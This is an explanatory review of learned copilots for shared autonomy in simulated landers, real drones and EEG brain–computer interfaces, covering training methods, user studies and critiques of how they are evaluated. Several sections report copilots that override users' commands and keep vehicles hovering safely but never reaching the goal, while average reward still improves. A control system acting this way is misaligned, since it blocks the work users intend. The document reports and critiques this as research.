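Schaff and Walter update the network with a modified version of proximal policy optimization, a common on-policy algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. During the first 100,000 steps, the copilot outputs only zeros while a second output of the network learns to predict the return the pilot earns alone. Training takes 100 million steps, which would be about 23 days of uninterrupted play at the lander's 50 steps per second, so a person could not realistically be the training pilot.

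### Why the copilot needs no goal

The value of avoiding a crash does not depend on where the user wants to land, so the copilot trains without a list of goals, their probabilities, or feedback on whether the user arrived. Schaff and Walter use the reward for reaching the goal only to train expert pilots for their simulations. If a user changes goals mid-flight or invents a new one, the copilot has no estimate of the old goal to correct.

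A copilot trained only for safety can cancel every command and keep the vehicle still. Training it to minimize its corrections as well is meant to prevent this. Suppose each of a user's commands has size 1 and one in ten is dangerous. Cancelling all of them makes the average correction 1 per step, while cancelling only the dangerous ones makes it 0.1, so the policy with the smaller correction leaves nine in ten commands unchanged.

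This protection becomes weak when the pilot is bad. If nine commands in ten are dangerous, the penalty is 0.9 for selective cancelling and 1 for blanket cancelling. With such a small gap, a network that is only approximately optimal might never find the selective policy. The size of a correction is also a poor measure of how much it interferes. A lander sinking gently toward its site needs only slightly more thrust to hover above it forever, so a small correction could keep the flight safe but prevent the user from ever landing.

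### Pilots cloned from novices

Schaff and Walter wanted a copilot that could help many people without further training, so they looked for surrogate pilots with varied and human-like faults. They collected 100 flights from nine participants in the lander game, and 30 flights from 14 participants in a simulated drone task. The participants were novices, but they could practise beforehand for as long as they liked.

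For each participant, they trained a network to predict the person's action from the state, a technique called behavioural cloning. The clones, which they call imitation pilots, flew very badly and made mistakes that looked human. During the copilot's training, the program switched at random from one clone to another with probability 0.001 per step, or about once every 1,000 steps. The longest lander flights last 1,000 steps, so the copilot usually trained with one style of flying for a long stretch.

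The clones crashed the lander on 99.6% of flights, but they may still be close to how novices really fly this version of the game. In *To the Noise and Back*, a 2023 study from the same institute, 17 people flew a lander with continuous controls and crashed on 98% of the flights they made without help.

For comparison, Schaff and Walter also trained copilots with laggy and noisy pilots like those from 2018, and then tested each copilot with each kind of pilot. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the success rate and the second is the crash rate, over 1,000 flights. This is the lander game:

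| Copilot's training pilot | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitation pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 0.389 / 0.567 | 0.199 / 0.794 | 0.003 / 0.996 |
| Laggy | 0.552 / 0.397 | 0.493 / 0.495 | 0.009 / 0.988 |
| Noisy | 0.828 / 0.073 | 0.866 / 0.036 | 0.147 / 0.481 |
| Imitation | 0.624 / 0.293 | 0.602 / 0.161 | 0.003 / 0.015 |

In the drone task, the pilot must fly a quadrotor to a floating target by setting its thrust and three torques, while the simulator adds small random gusts. The general reward penalizes crashing and flying out of bounds and favours slow, level flight.

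| Copilot's training pilot | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitation pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 0.676 / 0.234 | 0.772 / 0.212 | 0.018 / 0.900 |
| Laggy | 0.060 / 0.008 | 0.008 / 0.075 | 0.005 / 0.183 |
| Noisy | 0.700 / 0.202 | 0.917 / 0.002 | 0.004 / 0.758 |
| Imitation | 0.686 / 0.200 | 0.868 / 0.002 | 0.003 / 0.001 |

The noisy pilot's copilot nearly eliminated that pilot's crashes in both tasks and raised its success rate in the lander game from 0.199 to 0.866. The laggy pilot also landed far more often with this copilot than with its own. Schaff and Walter suspect that random actions expose a copilot to a wider range of situations.

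The main evidence for training with imitation pilots is in the last column. In both tasks, only the copilot trained with imitation pilots could stop them from crashing. With the laggy and noisy pilots, it did worse in the lander game than the copilot trained with the noisy pilot, and about the same or slightly worse in the drone task. In early experiments, Schaff and Walter also tried training with a mixture of all three kinds of pilot. This helped the laggy and noisy pilots slightly, but the imitation pilots crashed much more often.

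### Safe flights that never arrive

In the lander game, the imitation pilots' own copilot cut their crash rate from 0.996 to 0.015, but their success rate stayed at 0.003. About 98% of their flights with the copilot ended in neither a crash nor a landing at the site, an outcome *To the Noise and Back* calls floating. Schaff and Walter write that every pairing did better with a copilot on every measure in this game, but the imitation pilots' success rate did not change.

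The drone result is worse because the copilot kept the drone from reaching a target that the pilot usually reached alone. Without a copilot, the laggy pilot reached the target on 67.6% of flights and crashed on 23.4%. With the copilot trained on laggy pilots, it crashed on only 0.8% but reached the target on only 6.0%, and about 93% of flights ended with the drone still in the air. Schaff and Walter report that the average reward for this pilot still rose from −24 to −0.3, the best of any copilot they tried with it, so a designer who compared copilots by average reward alone would have chosen this one.

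Training does not reward arriving, so a policy can satisfy a safety constraint while the task fails. A drone that hovers until time runs out, for example, is slow, level and undamaged. Training discourages hovering only to the extent that it requires larger corrections.

The two failures probably have different causes, though. In the drone table, the laggy pilot's copilot failed with all three pilots. It cut the noisy pilot's success rate from 0.772 to 0.008, so the copilot must be largely at fault. Schaff and Walter describe it as a strong stabilizing force that prevents crashes but also reduces successes. One guess that fits these results is that the laggy pilot, which repeats its last action 80% of the time, is so hard to keep stable that the threshold d was nearly out of reach. In that case, λ would have risen until large corrections carried almost no penalty.

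In the lander table, the imitation pilots failed with every copilot. The copilot that left them floating does allow landings, since it raised the laggy pilot's success rate from 0.389 to 0.624. The imitation pilots apparently can't finish a landing once something else keeps them upright. This makes sense because they were trained on recordings that mostly ended in crashes and contained very little slow, stable flight near the ground.

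With the noisy pilot's copilot, the imitation pilots landed at the site on 14.7% of flights, which seems to suggest that their commands did contain some useful direction. But some of those landings could be luck, since a pilot that gave no commands in *To the Noise and Back* succeeded on 27% of flights with that paper's copilot.

### The placebo copilot

Sixteen men, on average 26 years old, then flew the lander with a game controller. They used the copilot trained on the nine clones for half of their test flights and a placebo copilot, which always added zero, for the other half. They knew the two only as copilots A and B. Participants practised with and without a copilot before 20 test flights in each condition. Schaff and Walter randomized the order of the copilots and the tasks.

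Every participant succeeded significantly more often with the learned copilot, and their average success rate with it was 90%. This was the same network that had left the clones floating. Unlike the clones, people could evidently use a stable lander to reach the site. The clones were good enough to train this copilot, but judging it by their performance would have been very misleading.

The same 16 people also played Lunar Reacher, where the target is a random point in the air. The copilot had never trained on this task and received no information about which task the player was doing. Again, every participant's success rate improved significantly. This is the best evidence that leaving out the goal has a practical benefit, since reaching a top corner of the screen requires a very different flight from landing on a pad.

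Participants rated the learned copilot higher than the placebo for helpfulness, trustworthiness, responsiveness, collaboration and consistency. The consistency rating is odd, because the placebo always did nothing. Schaff and Walter suggest that people who did not understand the physics may have blamed the placebo for the lander's behaviour. I give little weight to the blinding, since most players could probably tell within a few flights which copilot was helping.

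The 90% is also higher than the success rates in the 2018 study, in which participants succeeded on 30% to 80% of flights with a copilot adjusted to each of them. Schaff and Walter warn against a strict comparison because their players had continuous controls, while the 2018 players had discrete ones and a lander with sturdier legs.

### When the copilot overrides people

The drone study used the same design with another 16 participants, 14 men and two women, and found smaller benefits. Eleven participants crashed significantly less often with the copilot, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. With 20 flights per condition, the tests could easily miss a moderate improvement, so more participants may have benefited than these counts show.

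Participants again preferred the learned copilot to the placebo and found it more helpful and trustworthy. But they commonly observed that it often overrode their commands in order to stabilize the drone, which led to more timeouts. This was a milder form of the problem in the simulations. The study used the copilot trained on clones. That copilot had barely changed the laggy pilot's success rate and had raised the noisy pilot's to 0.868. Schaff and Walter did not give people the copilots trained on laggy or noisy pilots, so there is no direct test of whether training on clones produces a better copilot for real people.

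The trade-off depends partly on the target return d. Tan and colleagues object that choosing this target takes a deep understanding of both the environment and the user. Their method instead maximizes the return under a limit on interventions, but this brings back a task reward, which in their lander game is given for landing at the site.

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* says the 2020 method is limited because its help ignores the user's goal. The IDA copilot replaces a user's command only if the replacement has a higher expected return for every possible goal. Braking hard just above the ground passes this test because it is better than crashing, whatever the landing site. Hovering should usually fail because the user's descent is the better action for at least one site. This method requires an expert that has trained with the goals and can estimate an action's value for each of them, which is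 the sort of knowledge Schaff and Walter wanted to avoid needing.

Another answer is to keep the smallest correction but check safety at every step. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, did this in a realistic car racing simulator. They define a margin as the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller. A network learns V(s), the smallest margin that would still occur if the car drove as safely as possible from now on, and Q(s, a), the same quantity if it first takes action a. The program then applies the action closest to the driver's own input for which

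Q(s, a) ≥ k · V(s)

with k between 0 and 1. If V is 2 metres and k is 0.9, an action may reduce the future margin to 1.8 metres in one step, but no further. Slow driving earns nothing in itself here, and the training requires no surrogate pilot. The safety guarantee is only as good as the learned values, however.

Oh and colleagues divided 83 people into three groups. One drove with this filter, one with a filter that takes over completely at the last moment, and one with no filter. Drivers with the smallest-correction filter were safer and more satisfied than unassisted drivers, and felt no less in control. They also felt more in control than drivers with the last-moment filter.

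### From simulation to hardware

Schaff and Walter tested only in simulation and left physical robots to future work. *To the Noise and Back*, a 2023 paper from the same institute, TTIC, put a copilot on a real robot arm, but that copilot uses a diffusion model to replace the user's command instead of learning a residual. According to TTIC's overview, one reason for the change of method is that a copilot trained with a poor surrogate pilot may not work with real people, while a diffusion copilot can be trained without a surrogate.

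*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) did put a residual copilot on a real arm. It still uses a surrogate pilot but builds it differently. In its simulations, a copilot trained with cloned pilots could earn the general reward without completing the task.

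## Drone landing with simulated novice pilots

Schaff and Walter left the goal out of training, and some of their copilots kept the vehicle safe but never let it reach the goal. When the pilot is simulated, the training program has access to the pilot's destination, so it can reward the copilot for reaching it without revealing where it is. The copilot then has to infer the destination from the pilot's commands.

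In *Learning to Assist Drone Landings*, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2020) at Monash University in Australia trained a copilot in this way for a simulated drone. Two studies with a real drone followed. The pilot knows which of several raised platforms to land on but watches from a distance, which makes it hard to judge how far away the drone is. The copilot sees the platforms through a camera under the drone but does not know which one the pilot wants.

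### From camera images to a velocity

The copilot consists of two networks. The first, the perception network, compresses RGB-D images (colour images with a distance for each pixel) into a short vector, 24 numbers long in the third study. During training, a second half of the network uses only this vector to reconstruct a clean depth map and the position of the nearest platform (in the later studies, a map of where the drone could land). This forces the vector to keep the information that matters for landing.

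The second network, the policy, takes this vector as input instead of the images, so it has much less to learn. In simulation, the average landing error was 0.67 m for simulated pilots alone, 0.37 m with a copilot trained on whole images and 0.25 m with one trained on the vector. With a copilot that was given the correct platform, the error was 0.10 m.

The policy learns with TD3, an algorithm from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). One network, the actor, outputs a continuous action, and two others, the critics, estimate the return that action will bring. Q-learning tends to overestimate returns, so TD3 trains both critics toward the lower of their two predictions and updates the actor less often than the critics.

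The actor's output r is a velocity, as is the pilot's command u. The drone flies at their average:

a = (u + r)/2

This is policy blending with the weight γ fixed at 0.5. The network can still learn how far to change each command, because it receives the pilot's command u before it chooses its own command r. If the pilot asks for 0.4 m/s forward, an output of 0.4 leaves the command unchanged, 0.8 raises the speed to 0.6, and −0.4 stops the drone. The network's own top speed, which was 1.2 m/s in the second study, limits the size of the change.

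The first study averaged the pilot's command u with the copilot's output r, except when r was smaller than 0.25, in which case the pilot's command went through unchanged. The reward penalized the size of r, which encouraged the copilot to output zero when it had no reason to intervene, and averaging with zero would have halved the pilot's speed. But the cut-off makes the speed jump. If the pilot asks for 1, an output of 0.2 leaves the speed at 1, while an output of 0.3 cuts it to 0.65. The later studies always averaged the two and penalized the difference between r and u instead, so the copilot yields by copying the pilot.

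### Pilots with adjustable faults

Backman and colleagues wrote a program to act as surrogate pilots, with a few adjustable traits whose values were redrawn throughout training. The first study varied skill and conformity. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, the second study, added how abruptly the pilot moves the joystick and how far the pilot pushes it, which limits the speed. Each trait is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely.

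A simulated pilot does not know exactly where its platform is. It starts with a guess and corrects it at every step, five times per second:

new guess = old guess + conformity · (r − u)/K₁ + skill · (true position − old guess)/K₂

where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Suppose K₂ is 10 and the guess is 1 m off. Ignoring the conformity term, a pilot with skill 1 removes a tenth of the remaining error at each step and is about 0.35 m off after two seconds. A pilot with skill 0 never improves alone. The conformity term moves the guess in the direction in which the copilot is pulling, as if the pilot thought that the copilot might know better.

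In the second study, pilots with low conformity also resist the copilot. The program adds up the recent disagreement between pilot and copilot, multiplies it by one minus the conformity, and adds the result to the pilot's command. A less conforming pilot therefore pushes harder the longer the copilot opposes it. Schaff and Walter's cloned pilots did not react to the copilot this way.

Before descending, some simulated pilots fly straight to the guessed position and others move along one axis at a time. They may pause or change altitude on the way. In the first study, some also headed for a neighbouring platform before correcting themselves.

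Over 1,000 simulated landings, a copilot trained with all four pilot traits succeeded 96.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% for one trained with the older two-trait pilots. But the test pilots came from the four-trait program, which favours the copilot trained with it.

### A reward for the right platform

The reward in the second study was

R = −0.375‖u − r‖ − 12e + 5p − h(40x² + 3.5z²)

The first term penalizes disagreement with the pilot. At landing, e is the drone's distance from the centre of the requested platform, and p is 1 if all four legs are on a platform and −1 otherwise. The last term penalizes sideways speed x and vertical speed z near the ground, where h rises from 0 at a set height to 1 at the platform. The terms for p and speed belong to the general reward, and the term for e belongs to the task reward.

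Suppose the copilot can't infer which of two platforms, 1.4 m apart, is the pilot's target. If we measure distance in metres and ignore speed and disagreement, the reward is 5 for landing on the right platform and 5 − 16.8 = −11.8 for landing on the wrong one, so choosing at random gives −3.4 on average. Landing midway between them gives −8.4 − 5 = −13.4. The copilot should therefore commit to one platform if it has to land, although waiting for more evidence would be better.

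Backman and colleagues removed the terms in turn to see what each contributed. Without the speed terms, the copilot landed too fast. Without p, it came down near the platform but often not safely on it. Removing e made the copilot take the least skilled simulated pilots to the wrong platform but hardly affected the others. The general reward and the penalty for disagreement were apparently enough for pilots who already fly roughly to the right place.

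Only the actor flies with real people, so the critics can use information that the copilot will not have in flight. In the second study, the critics received the position of the requested platform. Without this information, the copilot landed correctly and safely only 55% of the time at the end of training. The versions with it reached that level in the first 22% of training. The second study also gave the actor a memory of earlier commands. The first copilot had only an average over the previous second, which sometimes made its help inconsistent.

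In tests with simulated pilots, the resulting copilot had an average landing error of 0.053 m, compared with 0.042 m for one whose actor was also given the right platform. Having to infer the goal therefore added about a centimetre to the error with these pilots.

### Thirty-three people and a simulated drone

In the first study, 33 people flew a simulated drone in their web browsers without supervision. Five platforms stood in a row leading away from the viewer, about 4 m apart. After up to 14 practice landings, each participant made 16 landings alone and 16 with the copilot, in an order that varied between participants.

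| Measure | Alone | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the requested platform | 26.44% | 74.85% |
| Landed on any platform | 29.50% | 93.76% |
| Median distance from the requested platform | 1.06 m | 0.29 m |
| Mean distance from the requested platform | 1.35 m | 1.02 m |
| Variance of that distance | 1.24 m² | 2.33 m² |

The copilot nearly eliminated crashes, but it identified the right platform on only 79.34% of landings. With the copilot, pilots usually landed either close to the centre of the right platform or about 4 m away on a neighbouring one, so the median error fell sharply while the mean barely changed and the variance rose.

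Most of the wrong landings began with an ambiguous command. Novices misjudged depth and often tried to land in the gap between two platforms. In 68% of the wrong-platform landings, the pilot was trying to descend in the last three seconds. In another 21%, the pilot did little or nothing while the copilot flew to the wrong place. The copilot was probably just wrong about the goal. Backman and colleagues argue that a pilot would rather land safely in the wrong place than crash, which may be true, but the reward in this study had no separate term for crashing. It covered the distance from the requested platform, progress toward it and the size of the copilot's actions.

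They also conclude that people of every skill level did better with the copilot than experienced participants did alone. The comparison uses each person's median error, which hides most landings on the wrong platform. Someone who makes that mistake a fifth of the time can still have a very small median error.

Without help, the simulated pilots were also more accurate than the participants they stood in for. Their average error was 0.67 m, about half that of the participants, so the copilot had probably had too little practice with pilots who aim at the gap. Participants still found the drone more usable with the copilot, although some complained that its help was inconsistent, because it sometimes landed the drone by itself and at other times only adjusted the path.

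### Nine platforms and a real drone

For *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, 28 people flew a real drone from 11 m behind the centre of a three-by-three grid of platforms. Each platform was half a metre wide, and their centres were 1.4 m apart. Each person made ten landings alone and ten with the copilot, and half started with the copilot. A landing counted as successful only if it was slow, on the right platform and made without help from an automatic safety system that took over if the drone was about to leave the flying area.

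With the copilot, the success rate rose from 51.4% to 98.2%, the average landing error fell from 0.325 m to 0.091 m, and participants took about two thirds as long. The worst participant with the copilot succeeded on 90% of landings, compared with 80% for the best participant without it. This is evidence that novices with help can outperform experienced pilots without it, and it is much better evidence than the medians in the first study.

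The copilot had improved, but inferring the target platform was probably also easier. In the browser study, people without the copilot missed their target by a median of 1.06 m, and the halfway point to the next platform was about 2 m away. In this study, they missed by 0.159 m, and the halfway point was 0.7 m away. Their error was less than half as large relative to the spacing, so even a simple rule that steered to the nearest platform might have done well. The study did not test such a rule with people.

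The copilot changed the pilot's commands little when the drone was more than 1.5 m from the requested platform. It intervened more as the drone came closer, then less again in the last 0.3 m, where few corrections were left to make. The rise resembles the distance-based confidence curves that Dragan and Srinivasa specified by hand, but the copilot learned it in training.

People's behaviour changed within ten assisted landings. They flew faster, descended more aggressively and aimed less carefully, and some described themselves as "reckless". The average landing error rose from 0.08 m in the earlier landings to 0.11 m in the last four, which included four of the five failures. Five failures are too few to establish a trend, but the increase in error was statistically significant. The simulated pilots could conform to the copilot, but none of their four traits made them less careful as they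 came to trust it.

### Photographs, landings and turning

In the third study, *From Novice to Skilled*, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2023) added a second task and let the pilot turn the drone. Each mission contained up to two inspections followed by a landing. In each inspection, the pilot had to take a photograph showing all four corners of a platform. For both tasks, the drone had to be within 20 degrees of the platform's orientation. The copilot now had to infer the task as well as the platform.

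The previous algorithm was no longer good enough, succeeding on 41.7% of landings and 12.8% of inspections at the end of training. A revised version, in which the actor and critics share one memory network, reached 91.7% and 94.6%. Another network learned to extract information from that memory, such as how long ago the pilot had asked for a photograph. In tests with simulated pilots, the old copilot took the picture 0.08 seconds after the request, while the new one waited an average of 1.5 seconds, which gave it time to line up the drone.

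Twenty-nine people flew the same six missions three times: with the copilot alone, with the copilot and signal lights on the drone, and with the copilot and a HoloLens, an augmented reality headset that drew the drone's position and direction on the floor. Ten of them came back the following week to fly without any help.

| Measure | Copilot | Copilot and lights | Copilot and headset | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
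| Successful landings | 95.98% | 96.55% | 94.25% | 16.67% |
| Successful inspections | 96.55% | 96.06% | 96.06% | 54.29% |
| Landing time per metre | 13.83 s | 14.34 s | 15.73 s | 24.53 s |
| Inspection time per metre | 11.11 s | 8.94 s | 12.14 s | 11.38 s |

Success rates across the three assisted conditions averaged 95.59% for landing and 96.22% for inspection, compared with 16.67% and 54.29% when pilots flew alone. The unassisted figures come from only 60 landings and 70 inspections, and half of the ten pilots never landed successfully alone. Pilots flew alone last, so the extra practice should have helped them. But they had also just flown 18 missions with a copilot that did the precise work, which may have hurt them. Neither effect could fully explain so large a difference, but its exact size is uncertain.

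Much of the difficulty came from turning. Once the drone faces the pilot, pushing the stick right moves it to the pilot's left. People flying alone landed with an average orientation error of 36 degrees, well over the limit. The copilot reduced the error to about 5 or 6 degrees.

The copilot could do little about the same confusion on the way to a platform, when it did not yet know where the pilot wanted to go. People often flew in the wrong direction, and the safety system stepped in 119 times during the 522 assisted missions, compared with once in the entire previous study. In this study, missions in which it stepped in could still count as successful, so some successes may have depended on its hand-set takeover as well as the learned copilot.

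### Red and green lights

In the second study, many participants liked how unobtrusive the copilot was, and some had not noticed it at all. Others complained that it was "completely invisible" and that they did not know what it was doing or what it needed from them. This uncertainty can affect performance as well as comfort, because the copilot relies on the pilot's commands to infer what the pilot wants. A pilot who can't tell whether the copilot has identified the task doesn't know whether to wait, correct it or go ahead.

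Backman and colleagues let the copilot turn on a red or green light. They changed how the simulated pilots react so that the copilot could learn when to use the lights without a written rule. After several steps of green, a simulated pilot asks for the photograph or begins to descend. After several steps of red, it cuts its commands to at most half their size, so the copilot can move the drone more easily. Some simulated pilots ignore the lights, some respond to them but can proceed without them, and some proceed only after green. With that last group, the copilot can complete a task only if it learns to signal.

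The copilot receives a small penalty for each light it shows. If a light stays on too long, the simulated pilots become frustrated and stop responding for a while. This encourages the copilot to show green mainly when the drone is ready.

The researchers did not tell participants what the colours meant, but most quickly worked it out. The same copilot ran in all three conditions and only the visibility of its lights changed, so the comparison isolates the lights' effect well. Seeing the lights cut inspection time by 19.53% and distance flown by 17.86%, because people asked for the photograph sooner. It did not significantly change success rates or speed up landings.

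Participants also reported less mental demand and effort. On a scale from 0 to 4, their agreement that they understood what the copilot wanted them to do rose from 2.45 to 3.38. They ranked the lights first, ahead of the headset, which helped with orientation but was uncomfortable for some.

The lights still convey very little information. Green indicates that conditions are good for the task the copilot has inferred, but it does not identify the platform, so it may not help a pilot notice a wrong guess. Waiting for green can also slow pilots down. In one mission, the drone started close to the platform and lined up with it, so the copilot had little evidence of the pilot's intent and showed green late. Some pilots hovered until the light changed when they would otherwise have landed.

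### What the real flights relied on

The second study tested the transfer to a real drone by having the simulated pilot fly it before any participants did. With the copilot, the simulated pilot succeeded on 49 of 50 landings, and the average error was only 0.027 m larger than in simulation. Because the pilot was the same both times, this test separates inaccuracies in the simulated drone and cameras from inaccuracies in the model of people.

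The gap is small partly because the copilot outputs target velocities rather than motor thrusts. An ordinary flight controller converts these to thrust and compensates for many of the differences between the real drone and the simulated one. The simulator also added random disturbances that grew stronger near the ground, where a real drone's own airflow makes it unstable.

The researchers used domain randomization for the camera images, varying the lighting, using 500 surface materials and adding artificial sensor noise. On images from the real flights, the perception network's average depth error was 0.035 m. It was 0.039 m after training with less varied scenes and 0.051 m after training without noise, so imitating the depth camera's faults mattered more than varying the surfaces. The third study also trained the network to map plain and detailed images of the same scene to the same vector,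 so the policy could train on plain images, which are much faster to render.

Indoors, fourteen motion-capture cameras around a circle 7.2 m across measured the drone's position and helped keep it stable. An experimenter handled each take-off, and the safety system kept the drone inside the circle.

These studies did not give the copilot the number or positions of the platforms, whereas the 2018 quadrotor test gave it the pad's location. The laboratory layout was also new to the copilot. But the copilot had trained entirely on raised platforms over a flat floor, and in the second study some of the training layouts were grids much like the real one.

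Backman and colleagues then took the third copilot outdoors and replaced the motion-capture system with a tracking camera on the drone. The only pilot was the first author, who had helped design the copilot and flew 20 missions with it and 20 without. The landing success rate was 80% with the copilot and 45% without it, and the inspection success rate was 85% with it and 62.5% without. The drone drifted and responded late because its position estimates were worse, and the copilot had not trained with such delays. In a separate flight, the copilot stopped a deliberate attempt to land on an obstacle.

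## A cursor copilot for a brain–computer interface

The novice drone pilots often misjudged where to go, but the joystick reliably transmitted their hand movements. A brain–computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands, is less reliable. It may decode "right" when the user is trying to move a cursor left.

In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee, Sangjoon Lee and colleagues added two copilots to a brain–computer interface at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). One is a network trained by reinforcement learning that helps steer a cursor. The other helps a robot arm move blocks and works mostly by fixed rules.

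### Weak evidence from the scalp

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes in a cap. The skull weakens and blurs the brain's signals before they reach the electrodes, and the muscles of the eyes and jaw add voltages of their own. Implanted electrodes give a much better signal but require neurosurgery. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, a preprint of the study, describes EEG's poor signal-to-noise ratio as the critical limit on decoder performance.

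Even poor commands can make a copilot fairly sure of the target, though, if it remembers them. Each command shifts the probabilities of the goals as the joystick pushes did in the example of the two cups, but by less. If the decoder tells left from right correctly 60% of the time, four more "lefts" than "rights" raise the left target's probability from 0.5 to 0.84. In practice it takes longer than this calculation implies, because errors in EEG tend to persist from one moment to the next.

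It also matters which directions the decoder confuses. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026) studied a program that receives a decoder's outputs and always heads for the most probable goal. They proved that if every goal produces its own pattern of outputs, the expected number of steps toward a wrong goal stays below a fixed limit, however long the task lasts. If two goals produce the same pattern, the errors never stop. A decoder could recognize eight of ten goals perfectly, be unable to separate the other two, and still be 90% accurate.

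In simulations, five decoders that were all 50% accurate had total losses from not knowing the goal that ranged from 22.7 to 162.6. For two decoders of real EEG, each 35.1% accurate on validation data, these losses differed 9.6-fold. The EEG comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two decoders' accuracies differed on the held-out data used to measure the losses (48.3% and 34.7%).

The proof assumes that the outputs depend only on the goal, but a person watching a cursor also reacts to where it goes. If a decoder can't tell left from up, the left and top targets look alike at first. Once the cursor drifts too high, though, a user who wants the left target will try to move down.

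### Brain signals or eye movements?

The decoder in the UCLA study used a convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns in data, to extract features from the EEG. A Kalman filter then turned those features into a cursor velocity. The filter keeps a running estimate and moves it only part of the way toward each new measurement, so a brief misreading has little effect. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the system also kept adjusting the decoder while people used it.

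To train the network, participants first repeated movements named on a screen, such as "Left Leg", for 20 seconds at a time. A paralysed participant attempted the movement.

People look where they want the cursor to go, and EEG electrodes pick up eye movements. A decoder might therefore learn to follow the eyes, even though the cursor would still appear to be controlled by brain activity. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues added a training task in which the words "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight positions. The cursor moved toward the words if the decoder detected the correct movement and away from them if it detected the opposite one. Since the position of the words was unrelated to the movement, following the eyes would have hurt the decoder's performance.

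They then tried to recover the position of the words from the network's internal state, but the results were not consistently above chance (12.5%). This is good evidence that the decoder was not simply tracking gaze, although it does not show how much of the cursor's movement came from the user once a copilot was helping.

### The learned copilot

The cursor copilot was trained with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that Schaff and Walter adapted for their residual copilot. Its network has two layers of 64 units followed by an LSTM, a type of layer that carries information from one step to the next. Memory did not help the 2018 copilot, but it should be more useful with EEG, where the current command is poor evidence of the user's goal.

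In Hart (2025), *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, Sangjoon Lee says the AI copilot infers intent from the surroundings, the task's dynamics, the history of control and the decoder's current output. Lee calls the reinforcement learning architecture relatively simple and expects more general models to do better.

Training took 1.2 million steps, about 1% of what the residual copilot needed. At 50 steps per second, that would still be nearly seven hours of uninterrupted steering, so a surrogate pilot presumably supplied most of the commands.

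The test used eight targets arranged in a circle, each 8.2 cm from the centre of the screen. The user had to move the cursor to the highlighted target and hold it there for half a second. A trial ended when the user succeeded or after 24 seconds. Between trials, the user had to move the cursor back to a target at the centre.

Four people completed the study, three without motor impairments and one (S2) paralysed from the waist down by a spinal cord injury. With the copilot, S2 hit targets at 3.9 times the unaided rate and the others at 2.1 times, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, which carries the publisher's press release. The researchers reported 4.3 times for S2 in an earlier abstract, included in their dataset record *Data* (2025).

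Participant selection affects how far these figures apply to other people. Two more people with spinal cord injuries came for one day each, but their attempted leg movements did not change the EEG enough for the decoder to work well. Another two, one of them with a spinal cord injury, controlled the cursor but left for personal reasons. Of the four people with such injuries, two could not use this decoder well and only one finished. Lee and colleagues tested only leg movements in paralysed participants, and other movements or mental tasks might have worked better.

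### How much did the user contribute?

The 3.9-fold gain shows that the copilot made a large difference, but not how much S2's brain signals contributed to the assisted result.

If a program ignored the user and hit four targets a minute, someone who hits one a minute alone would appear to improve fourfold, and someone who hits two would appear to improve twofold. The weakest user would show the largest gain. The study's results, a 3.9-fold gain for S2 and 2.1-fold for the others, are therefore consistent with a copilot that interprets weak signals well, but also with one that does much of the steering itself.

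This is a real possibility in the cursor task because the only penalty for resting on a wrong target is lost time. A program could stop at all eight targets in turn and hit the right one within 24 seconds, even if it moved at only 2.6 cm per second between stops. At 10 cm per second, it would hit the right one in about five seconds on average. The copilot may not have used this strategy, but the hit rate can't rule it out. On an ordinary computer, a cursor that rests on the wrong icon may open it, so a test that penalized wrong selections would be more informative.

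The most direct check of the user's contribution would be to run the same copilot with scrambled brain signals. A user might hit two targets a minute alone and eight with the copilot, a fourfold gain. If the copilot still hits seven with scrambled signals, the user is adding very little, but if it hits only one, the copilot depends heavily on the user.

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, cites the UCLA study and warns that better performance can hide reduced user control. Nagarajan proposes keeping the decoded brain signals the same while changing the assistance, which would isolate the effect of the assistance. To isolate the user's contribution, researchers would have to keep the copilot the same and change the signals. Both tests are awkward to run on recordings, because a person would have responded differently to a cursor that moved differently.

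### Targets only the person can see

Another way to test the user's contribution is to give the user information that the machine lacks. *Multiagent Copilot Approach for Shared Autonomy between Human EEG and TD3* (Phang and Hirata, 2023) did this in a simulated 16-by-16 grid, using existing EEG recordings. A player moved one square at a time toward targets, some of which were missing from the machine's input.

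The arbitration rule was written by hand. Two decoders processed the same EEG, and if they chose the same move, the program provisionally took it. If they chose different moves, a policy trained with TD3 could break the tie by matching one of them. If all three differed, the program averaged the decoders' probabilities. Finally, a "blocker" network could replace a move it classified as risky with the policy's own.

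This combination scored higher than EEG alone on reaching targets and failed less often. It also scored higher than the policy alone on the hidden targets. The second comparison is more useful here because the policy had no information about those targets, so the brain signals must have supplied it. But the volunteers had imagined movements in response to prompts, without steering anything, so the experiment could not show how people adapt to a copilot.

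Phang and Hirata also calculated how much authority the person and the policy each had. When the two agree on every move and the blocker never intervenes, the formulas give each an authority of 1. This is a reasonable way to describe agreement, but it does not show whether the person or the policy was needed.

*Shared Autonomy with IDA*, from the same laboratory as the cursor copilot, avoids part of this problem because its program executes either the user's action or the copilot's at each step. Researchers can then count how often each was in control, but a copilot that acts on 5% of steps could still be making the most important decisions.

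### The robot arm and its fixed rule

In the robot-arm task, the user's decoded commands moved the arm over a table with four blocks and four crosses. The copilot located each "small cube" and "cross" using a camera and GroundingDINO, an existing network that finds objects matching a written description. When the arm came within 2.54 cm of the centre of an available block or cross, the program automatically picked up or placed a block. It also lowered the gripper as the arm approached.

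The object detector was learned separately from this task, and control switches to the program at a manually set distance, as in older systems that took over near a cup. On four of S2's seven longer trials, the program also used a hand-written score based on distance and the direction of the decoded movement. That version twice failed to place a block and once caused the wrong block to be picked up. Lee and colleagues included the resulting delays in their results.

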